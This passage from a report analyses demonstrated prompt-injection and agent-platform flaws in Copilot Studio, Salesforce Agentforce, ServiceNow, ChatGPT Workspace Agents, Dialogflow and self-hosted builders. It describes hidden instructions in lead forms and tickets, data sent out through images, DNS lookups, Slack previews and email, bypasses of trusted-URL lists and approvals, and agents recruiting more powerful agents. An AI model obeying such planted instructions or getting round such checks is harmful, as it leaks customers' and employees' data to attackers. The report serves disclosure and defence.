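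Microsoft classed ShareLeak as command injection, the failure to neutralise special elements in a user's input before they reach something that carries out commands. Most prompt injections contain only ordinary sentences, but Capsule's comment imitated a system message, and a platform can be expected to recognise and remove such imitations from a public form. That may have made ShareLeak easier than most prompt injections for Microsoft to accept as a defect in its product. This is a guess, since Microsoft's record doesn't describe what it changed.

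The CVSS score of 7.5 out of 10 reflects Microsoft's judgement that an attacker could be anywhere on the internet, needed no account, faced few technical obstacles and didn't depend on a mistake by an employee. Microsoft rated the potential loss of confidential data at the highest level. It also judged that the attack could neither alter data nor interrupt the service, which kept the score from going higher. The score doesn't account for what a particular agent could read, so it is the same for an agent connected to the lunch menu as for one connected to every customer's address.

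Microsoft had previously issued a CVE for a prompt injection flaw called EchoLeak, which scored 9.3 for severity. It patched the flaw in June 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as another example of the lethal trifecta, in which malicious text gets an assistant to put private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. EchoLeak is a limited precedent for Copilot Studio, because Microsoft designed the Microsoft 365 assistant itself and could hardly blame a customer's configuration.

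By the end of 2026, such CVEs had become more common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, had found three more ways to steal data from the same assistant by email. In their tests, Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks. All three vulnerabilities received CVE numbers, and Microsoft patched them between September and November. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

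The ShareLeak CVE could have been more useful to people who build agents. From its one-sentence description, a company could learn that Copilot Studio had exposed sensitive information and then look for past leaks, but the description mentions neither SharePoint forms nor prompt injection. A builder who read it in January could not tell which agents to check, and Capsule did not publish its explanation until 12 weeks later.

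## Salesforce Agentforce: instructions hidden in public web forms

Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies showed that a stranger could steal data through Salesforce's Agentforce by filling in a public form. Agentforce agents work on the records in Salesforce's customer database. All three attacks were demonstrations, as were those on Copilot Studio.

The form comes from Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature for collecting leads, which are people or companies that might become customers. Companies use such forms on their websites and at conferences and trade shows. Suppose the shop starts supplying other shops and puts a form for wholesale enquiries on its website. A visitor enters a name, company, email address and message, and Salesforce saves them as a new lead in the shop's database. The visitor needs no account, and nobody has to read the message before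 Salesforce saves it.

Some days later, an employee asks the agent to deal with the new enquiry. The agent opens the record and reads whatever the visitor typed, including any instructions. In the Copilot Studio attacks, the stranger's email or form started the agent, but here an employee starts it, so the hostile text may stay in the database until someone asks about that lead.

### ForcedLeak: an image and an expired domain

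Noma Security reported the first of these flaws to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and published it on September 25 as ForcedLeak. Noma had recently raised $100 million for a product that secures AI agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Noma itself gave the flaw its CVSS score of 9.4 out of 10 (Dataconomy, 2025). That score isn't comparable to the 7.5 that Microsoft gave ShareLeak, because a company that finds a flaw has more reason to rate it highly than the company that has to fix it.

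*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum post that reproduces Noma's full report. Noma's researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered, so they knew it would respond to requests that had nothing to do with sales. They then looked for a form field with enough room for instructions. The name, company and email fields hold 40 to 80 characters each, but the description field holds 42,000, which is enough for several thousand words.

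Noma filled that field with a short list of questions, as though from a curious customer. The list included a request for the email addresses of the company's other leads. The last item was an instruction for the agent to end its answer with an image and put those email addresses in the image's web address.

An image can carry data out because a browser has to request it from a server. The request contains the image's full web address, including any data placed in it, and whoever runs the server can record it even if the image doesn't exist. When the employee asked about the lead, the agent looked up the other leads and put their email addresses in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then sent the email addresses to Noma's server when it tried to display the image. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison calls this a "classic lethal trifecta image exfiltration bug". The technique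 was already familiar, and Zenity traces it from Microsoft's Bing in 2023 to EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Salesforce had a safeguard against this, a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images. But one listed domain's registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5, and the browser would then load images from Noma's server. EchoLeak had bypassed Microsoft's equivalent safeguard similarly, through a domain that Microsoft trusted.

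Noma correctly argues that no data could have left without a way around this list, but the expired domain may not have been the only way. The list as Noma published it also allowed every address under Amazon's cloud hosting domain, where any customer can rent space, so buying back the expired domain alone would probably not have stopped data from leaving.

The test is weaker evidence of how often the attack would succeed. Noma calls the employee's request realistic, but also labels it "optimized". The employee asked the agent to check the lead, respond to the lead's questions and draft an email with the results, which comes close to telling the agent to do whatever the lead asks. Noma doesn't report whether the attack would have worked with a plainer request, such as one for a summary.

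### The list of trusted addresses

Salesforce regained the expired domain. It also began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs for Agentforce on September 8, 2025, according to *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025). That was six weeks after Noma reported the flaw and more than two weeks before it became public.

PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that before Salesforce's web app displays an agent's answer, it replaces every web address that is not on the trusted list with a placeholder. If the hidden instructions make the agent include an image hosted on an attacker's server, the browser never receives the image's address, so it makes no request to that server. The same step removes links to fake login pages that an employee might otherwise click.

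Like an access control, this check works outside the model, so an attacker can't get round it just by rewording the instructions. But it depends on the list being right, and a company whose agents need to show outside links has to add each address itself. PromptArmor advises against broad entries that cover sites where anyone can publish, and suggests allowing images only from domains that need to supply them. The expired-domain problem could also recur if the shop trusts the website of a marketing agency that later closes, because somebody else could buy the agency's domain while it is still on the shop's list.

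The control also doesn't cover everything an agent can do. For example, an agent can send an email without displaying a web address. PromptArmor points out that the agent's use of tools needs other defences, such as human approval.

### PipeLeak: data sent by email

Capsule Security, which also found ShareLeak, used this gap in an attack called PipeLeak, which it published in April 2026. According to the account on longform.social, Capsule again put instructions into a public lead form. When an internal user asked the agent to review the lead, the agent used its ordinary function for reading leads to fetch customer data, then emailed the data to an outside address.

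The list of trusted addresses didn't stop the attack, because the attack sent the data out in the email itself, not through an image or a link. The agent could also fetch many leads at once, so Capsule's demonstration shows that one form submission could expose many people's details. It doesn't establish how much of a large database an attacker could copy before someone noticed.

Salesforce had partly blamed customers' configuration. But a builder who connects email to a lead-handling agent is hardly misusing the product, because answering an enquiry usually means writing to the person who made it.

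Salesforce then changed the default so that an employee must approve each email the agent prepares before it goes out. In Capsule's scenario, an employee who read the message before approving it could notice that it listed other people's details or was addressed to someone other than the lead.

### SalesBleed: data in a domain-name lookup

Zenity, whose researchers had attacked the copy of McKinsey's agent, reported more flaws to Salesforce on June 1, 2026, and published them as SalesBleed on September 24. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the main attack. It started with a Web-to-Lead form, as ForcedLeak did, and used domain-name lookups to get data past the trusted-address control.

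Computers on the internet find each other by numeric address. Before a browser can load anything from a named site, it has to look up the site's address through the Domain Name System (DNS). If no nearby server has the address stored, the query goes to a name server chosen by the domain's owner.

The owner of a domain can put almost any text in front of its name and can record every name that people look up under it. So if an attacker owns a domain and gets a browser to look up "acme-40000" in front of it, the attacker's name server receives that text, which reveals that a customer called Acme has a deal worth $40,000. The server receives the text even if no such site exists, and blocking the connection to the site afterwards doesn't prevent the leak. Companies can't simply forbid lookups either, because their staff need them to use the web.

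A single name holds only about 250 characters, so this is a slow way to copy a database, but it is enough for the company names, deal sizes and email addresses that Zenity used in its demonstration.

The trusted-address control should have removed the address before it reached the browser. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the control mishandled certain domain endings and special sequences of characters. It apparently failed to recognise some text that the browser treated as a web address. Agentforce could then put customer data in the address of an image, much as in ForcedLeak, and the browser looked up that address without anyone clicking.

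According to Antipov, the agent could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content, even though the request containing the data had already gone out. An employee seeing this would reasonably conclude that the safeguard had worked and would have no reason to report anything.

Zenity also found a way to get data out through Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. When a message contains a link, Slack automatically contacts the linked site to prepare a preview. If the link's address contains customer data, the site receives that data as soon as the link appears in the channel, even if no one clicks it.

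The third flaw let an attacker send phishing messages rather than steal records. A standard Agentforce action for replying to Slack conversations didn't require confirmation, and its messages didn't clearly show who had requested them. A poisoned lead could make the agent post a message that tricks employees into giving up a password or opening a harmful link. The message would come from the company's own agent in a private channel, where employees are probably less suspicious than they are of email from strangers.

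The fixes arrived in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Zenity reports the flaws |
| August 18 | Salesforce fixes the gap in the trusted-address control |
| August 19 | Zenity confirms that fix |
| August 20 | Zenity confirms that Slack messages now identify who started them |
| September 21 | Zenity confirms all fixes, including required approval before the agent posts to Slack |
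| September 24 | Zenity publishes its research |

The August date is right for the data leak, but Salesforce took another month to fix the unapproved Slack posts. Customers would have had trouble following these events. SalesBleed has no CVE number, according to 三村 (2026) in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, an article on a Japanese security site. In its disclosure policy, Salesforce promises to notify customers before publishing a flaw that they must act to fix. The promise doesn't cover flaws that Salesforce can repair on its own servers, even though a customer might want to know that its data had been exposed for 11 weeks after the report.

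### Three fixes for the ways out

Set side by side, the three cases differ mainly in how the data left:

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Public lead form | Public lead form | Public lead form |
| Records taken in the test | Email addresses of other leads | Many leads at once | Company names, deal sizes, email addresses |
| Way out | Image on an expired trusted domain | Email | Domain-name lookups and Slack previews |
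| Salesforce's main response | Enforced the trusted-address list | Made approval the default for email | Repaired the list's filter and required approval for Slack posts |

Salesforce addressed each way of getting data out after someone had demonstrated it. However, text that outsiders submitted through web forms still reached an agent that could read much more of the database than the record it was processing.

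Salesforce's own statements mostly support this reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce presented its ForcedLeak patches as a way to stop agents' output from reaching untrusted addresses. Salesforce did not claim that the agent would now ignore instructions in a lead. 三村 likewise describes the trusted-address list as one layer of defence that doesn't prevent prompt injection itself.

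Salesforce's *Security Advisories* say that Agentforce now also asks a person to confirm before it updates a customer's contact details, which Salesforce says should reduce "the likelihood and impact of prompt injection attacks". The change is relevant to an attack that Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury demonstrated on Salesforce's Einstein assistant. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how he planted records that took effect when a salesperson asked a routine question about recent cases. The assistant then rerouted customer contacts through domains he controlled. Asking for confirmation can stop the change to the records, but it doesn't stop the model from following the planted text.

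Salesforce has therefore added confirmation separately for contact updates, email and Slack replies. The Slack action still lacked confirmation when Zenity tested it in 2026, though it posed much the same problem as email. Salesforce could have covered all three from the start by requiring approval for every action that writes or sends something, unless the builder decides otherwise. That would also have made the agents slower to use, which may be why Salesforce didn't start with that rule.

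The pattern has exceptions. PromptArmor lists a setting that tries to detect prompt injection before the model acts on it, and another that replaces sensitive data, such as names and card numbers, with placeholders before the model receives them. Salesforce has therefore worked on what reaches the model as well as on what leaves. But the detector is still in beta and customers have to switch on the masking, so neither protects a builder who keeps the default settings. SalesBleed also only partly fits the pattern, because its image route was largely the same exit that ForcedLeak used, reopened by a mistake in the filter.

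There is also a good argument for first blocking the routes by which data can leave. Companies use these forms to hear from strangers, and they build the agents to save employees from reading every enquiry, so a vendor can't remove the untrusted text without removing most of the product. Limiting what planted instructions can achieve also follows David C's advice on prompt injection. After the first fix, attackers could no longer use the simplest method, and Zenity had to exploit an error in the filter to get an image address through.

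Connecting an agent to more services creates more ways for data to leak out. Salesforce has to find all of them, including the automatic behaviour of other programs such as Slack's previews, because an attacker needs only one.

Less attention has gone to what the agent may read. In Zenity's test, the agent component for general customer work had access to the company's accounts as well as its leads. Zenity considers this normal and says a typical setup also includes contacts. According to Antipov, the agent could read whatever the employee using it was allowed to see, which for a sales manager could be nearly everything.

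If the agent could have opened only the lead under review, all three thefts would have been pointless, because the attacker would have received a copy of their own form. This restriction wouldn't have prevented the phishing messages in Slack, which require no customer data. It would also have stopped the agent from checking whether an enquiry came from an existing customer. A company could allow that check without letting the agent list every account, but none of the three fixes made this the default.

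### No known thefts

Nobody has reported that criminals used any of these attacks. 三村 found no sign in public material that anyone had exploited SalesBleed. Noma discusses the damage ForcedLeak could have done "if exploited", and the account of PipeLeak describes Capsule's own demonstration. The OECD entry that wrongly treats ShareLeak as a real theft also covers PipeLeak, but it is equally weak evidence that criminals used PipeLeak.

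Criminals were interested in Salesforce data during this period and had other ways to reach it, which may partly explain why there are no known thefts through lead forms. Antipov recalls that in late 2025 a compromise of the connections run by Gainsight, a trusted supplier to Salesforce customers, put many customers' data at risk. That attack needed no hidden instructions.

It may also reflect how hard such a theft would be to see, since a domain-name lookup from an employee's browser looks much like the thousands of others it makes each day. The lead, however, stays in the database as evidence unless someone deletes it. Every new question about the lead gives the instructions another chance to work, and blocking one route for stolen data doesn't remove them. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, passes on Noma's advice to search existing leads for unusual instructions or formatting.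 The shop's owner could do much of this by sorting the wholesale enquiries by length and reading the longest ones herself, without asking the agent to summarise them.

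## ServiceNow and ChatGPT Workspace Agents: running agents in an employee's name

The attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce worked mostly because an agent followed instructions in an outsider's text. An outsider can also get the platform to treat them as an employee. Researchers found flaws of this kind in ServiceNow in 2025 and in OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents in 2026. Even careful builders could have done little about either flaw, because the vendors had made the faulty parts. In two related cases, in ServiceNow and Google's Dialogflow CX, someone with limited rights could reach much more than those rights allowed. All four attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and no real attack of these kinds is publicly known.

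### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

Large companies use ServiceNow to handle employees' requests, such as those for IT help or equipment. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed conversation paths. A newer product, Now Assist AI Agents, adds agents that plan their own steps and can change records. Employees often reach Virtual Agent through Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so ServiceNow has to accept messages from outside programs.

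ServiceNow must check whether each message comes from an approved program and which employee sent it. The program presents a secret, which works like a password. ServiceNow then matches the sender to an employee's account, a step known as account linking.

In January 2026, AppOmni, a company that sells security for online business software, published a flaw that defeated both checks and named it BodySnatcher. Its researcher Aaron Costello found that the connections ServiceNow had added for its AI agents used the same secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where those connections were active. Account linking then required only an email address, with no password or second login step such as a code from a phone. If an outsider had the secret and gave an administrator's email address, ServiceNow treated everything they sent as coming from that administrator.

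AppOmni thinks these two faults alone posed fairly little risk. An attacker could write to the IT support staff under a trusted name, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control.

The agents made the faults far more serious. Costello found that the same connection gave access to an internal component that starts agents. Any active agent would run, even outside the channels where it was deployed, if the user had the necessary permissions, and the outsider now had an administrator's permissions. According to AppOmni, people who knew the platform generally believed that, apart from testing, an agent could run only in a channel where someone had deployed it.

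ServiceNow also supplied every customer with sample agents, one of which could create records in any database table. Costello used it to create a user account and give that account the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in with full access to the platform.

As a safeguard, the sample agent's tool for creating records ran in supervised mode, which requires a person to approve each change. The agent asked for approval twice. Costello couldn't see the requests because the replies went elsewhere, but each time he waited about ten seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. ServiceNow accepted his approval because it had identified him as the administrator. Requiring approval can stop an agent that a stranger's text has misled, but it doesn't help when the attacker can give the approval.

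ServiceNow customers had not chosen the secret, the linking rule or the sample agent's abilities, but they could have stopped the impersonation by requiring a second login step for account linking. AppOmni warns that changing the setting isn't enough, because a script attached to the connection must also carry out the check. That is a lot to expect of someone who builds agents from menus, and switching off unused sample agents would have been easier. It would also have blocked the attack as Costello demonstrated it.

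AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability "uncovered to date". It offers no ranking to support this, and it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents. The two mistakes behind the vulnerability, a shared secret and a weak identity check, were common long before language models. AppOmni's more modest claim, that agents amplify traditional flaws, has better support, because without the agent these mistakes allowed little more than a misleading message to the support desk. AppOmni also reports that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the two affected products. That figure leaves out Fortune 100 companies that aren't its customers, and some of the customers it counts may not have had a vulnerable version.

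Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the sample agent, and emailed its customers the same day. Only customers running ServiceNow on their own servers had to install an update. The flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on January 12.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in another public database of flaws, contains a copy of that record with CISA's assessment of January 14. CISA recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control. The assessment dates from the week the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover later attempts on servers without the update. AppOmni adds that companies may have the same weak linking in connections they wrote themselves or bought elsewhere, which ServiceNow's fix doesn't change.

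### How one agent recruited a more powerful one

Costello had already published another attack on ServiceNow's agents in November 2025. That attack required an account on the company's ServiceNow system, but the account only had to be able to create tickets, not read other people's. In AppOmni's test, the attacker hid instructions in a ticket's description and waited for an administrator to ask an agent to categorise the ticket.

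The categorising agent could read and summarise tickets but had no tool for changing them. The instructions made the agent look for help copying text from a confidential ticket. ServiceNow lets agents find each other and hand over work, so the first agent recruited a second one that could read and update records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

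ServiceNow would have blocked the attacker from opening the confidential ticket directly. But both agents followed the attacker's instructions using the permissions of the administrator who had started the task. This is another confused deputy attack, with two agents instead of one. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test and didn't stop the attack.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible:

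- Both language models that customers could choose as the default for their agents supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find each other.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents into the same team if a builder published them to the same chat channel.
- Every agent became visible to the rest of its team when a builder published it.

AppOmni says that builders often don't realise their agents share a team. The categorising agent only read tickets itself, but through the other agents on its team it could do everything they could, and a colleague could add to that by publishing another agent. A builder who checked the categorising agent alone would have found little to worry about. A builder using Willison's lethal trifecta on this platform would therefore have to apply it to the whole team.

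In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records out of the company. The damage depended on which tools the team of agents had.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation instead of issuing a fix. Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI, and told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's position is reasonable because customers can change the team settings, whereas they had no part in choosing the secret behind BodySnatcher. But ServiceNow chose the defaults, and builders can hardly correct a setting they don't know exists.

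The attack works only if the agents' tools run without approval. In supervised mode, the administrator would have been asked to approve copying the confidential text and would have had good reason to refuse. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. It also recommends putting agents with different jobs on separate teams.

The second agent in the test had the same name as the sample agent that ServiceNow removed after BodySnatcher, though AppOmni describes its abilities more narrowly here. If it was the same agent, companies are no longer exposed to this exact attack. An attacker could still use a custom agent with similar tools instead.

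AppOmni doesn't report trying the attack without an account. A stranger might be able to plant the same instructions by emailing a company that automatically turns customers' emails into tickets. The stranger couldn't open the ticket later to collect the stolen text, so an agent would have to send it out, for example by email.

### AgentForger: a link that built an agent

OpenAI launched Workspace Agents on April 22, 2026, according to *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026). Employees describe a job in ordinary language, and ChatGPT helps turn the description into an agent that can use services such as Outlook, Gmail, Slack and Google Drive. The people who build these agents may well not be programmers. A sales consultant at Rippling, an early customer that OpenAI quotes, built one without an engineering team.

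According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an employee normally reviews a draft plan, adjusts the agent's tools, and can test the agent in a preview before creating it. Actions that write something, such as sending an email or editing a document, require approval by default.

Zenity found a way to run this process with a single click. It reported the flaw in June 2026 and published it in July as AgentForger. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* explains that an attacker could put an instruction for the builder into the address of a ChatGPT link. When a logged-in employee clicked the link, the page placed the instruction in the text box and submitted it automatically, as though the employee had typed it.

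The builder then completed the remaining steps without the employee. It made an agent from a ready-made template and attached services that the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, so no new permission screen appeared. It also switched off the approval requirement for Outlook, published the agent and set it to run on a schedule. Finally, it ran the agent in preview, which still acts on the employee's real accounts.

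From then on, the attacker could give the agent orders by email. On each scheduled run, the agent searched the employee's mailbox for messages from the attacker with a preset word in the subject line, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. It could run with the employee's browser closed, so the employee might never see it.

The link led to the real ChatGPT website, so an employee who checked the domain before clicking would have found nothing wrong. In Zenity's example, the link arrived in an email offering a time-saving agent template (The Decoder, *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*).

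#### A comparison with ordinary cross-site request forgery

Zenity classes AgentForger as cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attack on websites that is much older than AI agents. After a user logs in to a site, the browser can send proof of that login with later requests to the site, even if another site triggered them. If the web shop's owner is logged in to it and opens a malicious page, that page may be able to make her browser send the shop a request to change the bank account that receives its income. The request includes a valid login and nothing to show the shop that she didn't intend it.

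AgentForger used the victim's login in the same way, but the attacker got much more from it:

| | Ordinary request forgery | AgentForger |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim opens | A malicious page or link | A ChatGPT link with an instruction in its address |
| What the forged request does | Usually one action, such as changing a setting | Starts a builder that takes many steps |
| What the attacker receives | Usually no reply | The agent's results, by email |
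| What a further action requires | Another forged request | Another email to the agent |

Websites commonly prevent CSRF by putting an unpredictable code in their own forms and rejecting any request without it. The code alone might not have prevented AgentForger, because OpenAI's own page submitted the instruction and could have included a valid code. Showing the employee the instruction and waiting for her to confirm it with a click would have been more useful, because she would at least have had a chance to notice that it mentioned a stranger's email address.

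Zenity identifies a second fault, which has no close equivalent in ordinary CSRF. The builder let the instruction that created the agent also turn off the approvals meant to restrain it. The attacker turned them off and so never had to answer requests for approval, which was a necessary step in BodySnatcher.

AgentForger also differs from the form attacks on Agentforce, in which the agent treated a customer's comment as an instruction. In AgentForger, the ChatGPT agent builder received the attacker's text in the place meant for instructions, and the platform attributed it to the wrong person. Zenity applies the lethal trifecta to the case, with the link as the source of untrusted text. But because the attacker in effect built the agent, there was no legitimate builder who could have removed one of the three elements.

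#### Two disagreements in press accounts

The Hacker News reported that the forged agent ran every hour, while The Decoder reported every five minutes. The accounts differ because, according to Zenity's report, the builder created several hourly schedules and set them five minutes apart. The Decoder counts twelve schedules, so the agent checked for the attacker's orders every five minutes.

The press also confused two OpenAI products. The Hacker News described the affected product as Agent Builder, a drag-and-drop canvas that OpenAI was withdrawing, and The Decoder dated the builder to 2025. Both descriptions fit a separate developer tool that OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI later updated *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) to say that this tool would no longer be available from November 30, 2026, and to recommend Workspace Agents to customers who prefer to build in ordinary language. Zenity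 probably contributed to the confusion by referring to "ChatGPT's Agent Builder" in its announcement.

AgentForger affected the builder inside Workspace Agents, a product to which OpenAI was directing more customers. A company that relied on The Hacker News might have wrongly concluded that the product would be discontinued in November.

#### What the forged agent could do

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes the orders that Zenity gave its agent. In response to one short email, the agent mapped the organisation's people, roles, current projects and recurring meetings. In another email, Zenity told it to look for anything important in the files and email, and it returned the terms of a planned acquisition, a board presentation that mentioned job cuts, and a list of employees with their pay.

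The agent also found passwords in Slack messages and sent them to the attacker. Zenity had described the search to the agent as a graded exercise in preventing data leaks. A plainer request might not have worked, though Zenity doesn't mention trying one.

Other orders used the employee's identity instead of her data. The agent sent colleagues a Teams message in her name that linked to a fake login page. Zenity also tested a request to approve a payment of $242,500 and a calendar invitation that included the attacker. All of these came from the employee's real account. Zenity reports no actual payment, and the tests don't show how many colleagues would have believed the messages.

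#### Who was exposed, and what OpenAI changed

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) says that any organisation using Workspace Agents with connected business services was exposed until the fix. But the attack worked only if an employee clicked the link while logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service. Giving the agent orders by email, as in the demonstration, required that service to be a mailbox. OpenAI also left Workspace Agents off by default for Enterprise customers at launch, and administrators can decide which employees may build agents. The flaw therefore probably affected fewer people than Zenity's wording suggests, though those who had connected the most services were the most useful targets.

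Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8, less than seven weeks after the product's launch. According to Zenity, OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instruction. Customers didn't have to install anything. Zenity doesn't say whether OpenAI also stopped the builder from changing approval settings in response to a written instruction. If it didn't, an attacker who found another way to submit text to the builder could switch off approvals again.

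Neither Zenity nor the press accounts mention a real victim. The fix blocked new attacks by this route, but it may not have stopped agents already created this way, since a published agent runs on its schedule without the link. To check for such agents, Enterprise and Edu customers can obtain every agent's configuration, a record of changes and traces of each run, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). An agent created before June 8 that runs every five minutes and never asks for approval would deserve a closer look, especially if its supposed builder doesn't recognise it.

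### Google Dialogflow CX: from one agent to its neighbours

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chat and voice agents for customer service. Builders can add Code Blocks, short pieces of Python that check a customer's input or call another service. The security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in this feature on July 7, 2026, and explains it in *Rogue Agent* (2026).

All agents in the same Google Cloud project that used Code Blocks ran them in one shared environment, where a single file handled every block. Varonis found that a Code Block could overwrite this file, so someone allowed to edit one agent could insert code that also ran for the others. That code could read the other agents' conversations, send them to an outside server and make the agents post false messages, such as a request to log in again.

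The attacker needed permission to edit one of the agents, so The Hacker News (2026) considers a malicious employee or a criminal with a stolen developer account the realistic threat. But a company could have given someone that permission for a single harmless agent without knowing that it extended to the rest. The customer's builders couldn't have discovered the problem, because Google managed the shared environment and customers couldn't look inside it. The attacker could also restore the original Code Block afterwards, and the altered file would keep running.

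Google took longer to fix its flaw than ServiceNow or OpenAI. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. The Hacker News reports that the flaw received no CVE number. Both companies say they know of no real attack.

Google told Axios that customers didn't need to do anything (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026), but Varonis writes that it and Google both recommend checking past changes to agents. Both statements can be true if Google meant only that customers had no update to install. Google's logs did not record the replacement of the shared file, so a company looking for an earlier attack would have to start by checking for the edit that made the attack possible and who had permission to make that edit.

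Two other Dialogflow flaws broadly resembled Rogue Agent. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how someone who could edit an agent's links to outside services could gain rights across the project. Google fixed that flaw in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes a missing permission check that might have let a user with certain roles take over a project by importing a malicious file. Google patched it on March 15, 2026, three months before it fully fixed Rogue Agent.

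## Langflow, Flowise, Dify and n8n: attacks on self-hosted platforms

When Google or OpenAI fixes a flaw on its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once. The maker of a self-hosted platform can only publish a new version, and the flaw stays on each customer's server until someone there installs the update. Attackers search the internet for servers that haven't been updated. The attacks on Copilot Studio, Agentforce and ServiceNow were all demonstrations by researchers, but real attackers have tried to break into self-hosted platforms, and the US government lists some of these platforms' flaws as exploited.

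Much of the evidence comes from decoys, servers that security companies set up to look like real ones and record attacks. Decoys can show what attackers try and how quickly they try it, but not how many organisations they have stolen from, because decoys hold no genuine data.

### Why attackers want these servers

Suppose a relative of the shop's owner rents a small server and installs Langflow on it to save the owner a subscription fee. Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by joining boxes in a diagram. Flowise and Dify work similarly, and n8n's self-hosted edition does much the same job.

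Some of the boxes hold code that builders write for steps the menus lack, and the server runs it. Because the platform runs other people's programs as part of its normal work, a single missing login check may be enough to let an attacker run one too. On an ordinary website, the attacker would first have to find a way to make the server do something its designers never intended.

Besides the access tokens for its connectors, the shop's server would hold a model key, which lets a program use a paid language model at the key owner's expense. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz on what its decoys recorded, lists having so many credentials in one place among the main things that attract attackers to such servers. Its example is LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to several model companies and can hold a key for each.

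Many of these servers are also easy to find. An agent that answers customers has to accept messages from the internet, and the simplest way to allow that is to put the whole server online, including the editor used to design the agent. Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of cloud environments, but that figure covers much more than agent builders and doesn't show how much of the software outsiders can reach.

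### Langflow: two flaws with the same cause

The older of Langflow's two serious flaws, CVE-2025-3248, was in a function that checked builders' code. The function didn't require a login and could run parts of the code while checking them, so a stranger could run a program on the server. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, the flaw affects versions before 1.3.0. The security company Horizon3.ai published the details in April 2025, and in May CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 466 exposed Langflow servers around then.

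Langflow's developers fixed that flaw, but another, CVE-2026-33017, still let strangers run code on the server. Builders can publish a flow, Langflow's name for an agent's diagram, so that people without an account can use it. The function that prepared a public flow accepted a visitor's own version of the diagram, including any code in its boxes, and ran that code without isolating it from the rest of the server. VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* lists versions 1.8.1 and earlier as affected and cites Langflow's advisory for the fix in 1.9.0.

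According to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours*, Langflow disclosed the flaw on March 17, 2026, and the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempts to exploit it on its decoys about 20 hours later. Attackers first stole data from a decoy just under 25 hours after the disclosure.

Six internet addresses attacked the decoys in the first 48 hours. Four of them appeared within minutes of each other and sent identical text, so Sysdig thinks they probably belonged to one operator. Evidently, a few people can attack many servers in two days. CISA listed the flaw later in March, after Sysdig had published its findings, so an administrator who waited for the listing before updating would have been several days too late.

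### Flowise: a perfect score and a slow start

CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in Flowise, has a severity score of 10 out of 10. Builders can connect a Flowise agent to an outside tool server by entering the tool server's settings, and Flowise ran the text of those settings as code. Anyone who could submit settings could therefore take over the Flowise server. The flaw became public in September 2025, and version 3.0.6 fixed it.

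The security company VulnCheck reported the first known attack in April 2026. It estimated that at least 12,000 Flowise servers were then reachable from the internet, including those that had been updated. Owners of Flowise servers had more than six months between the disclosure and the first known attack, while owners of Langflow servers had 20 hours, and they could not have predicted this difference from the severity score.

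Part of the gap may come from how researchers detect attacks. The first attack that anyone noticed was in April, but an attacker who broke into a few real Flowise servers in the winter, without touching a decoy, might have left nothing for a security company to find.

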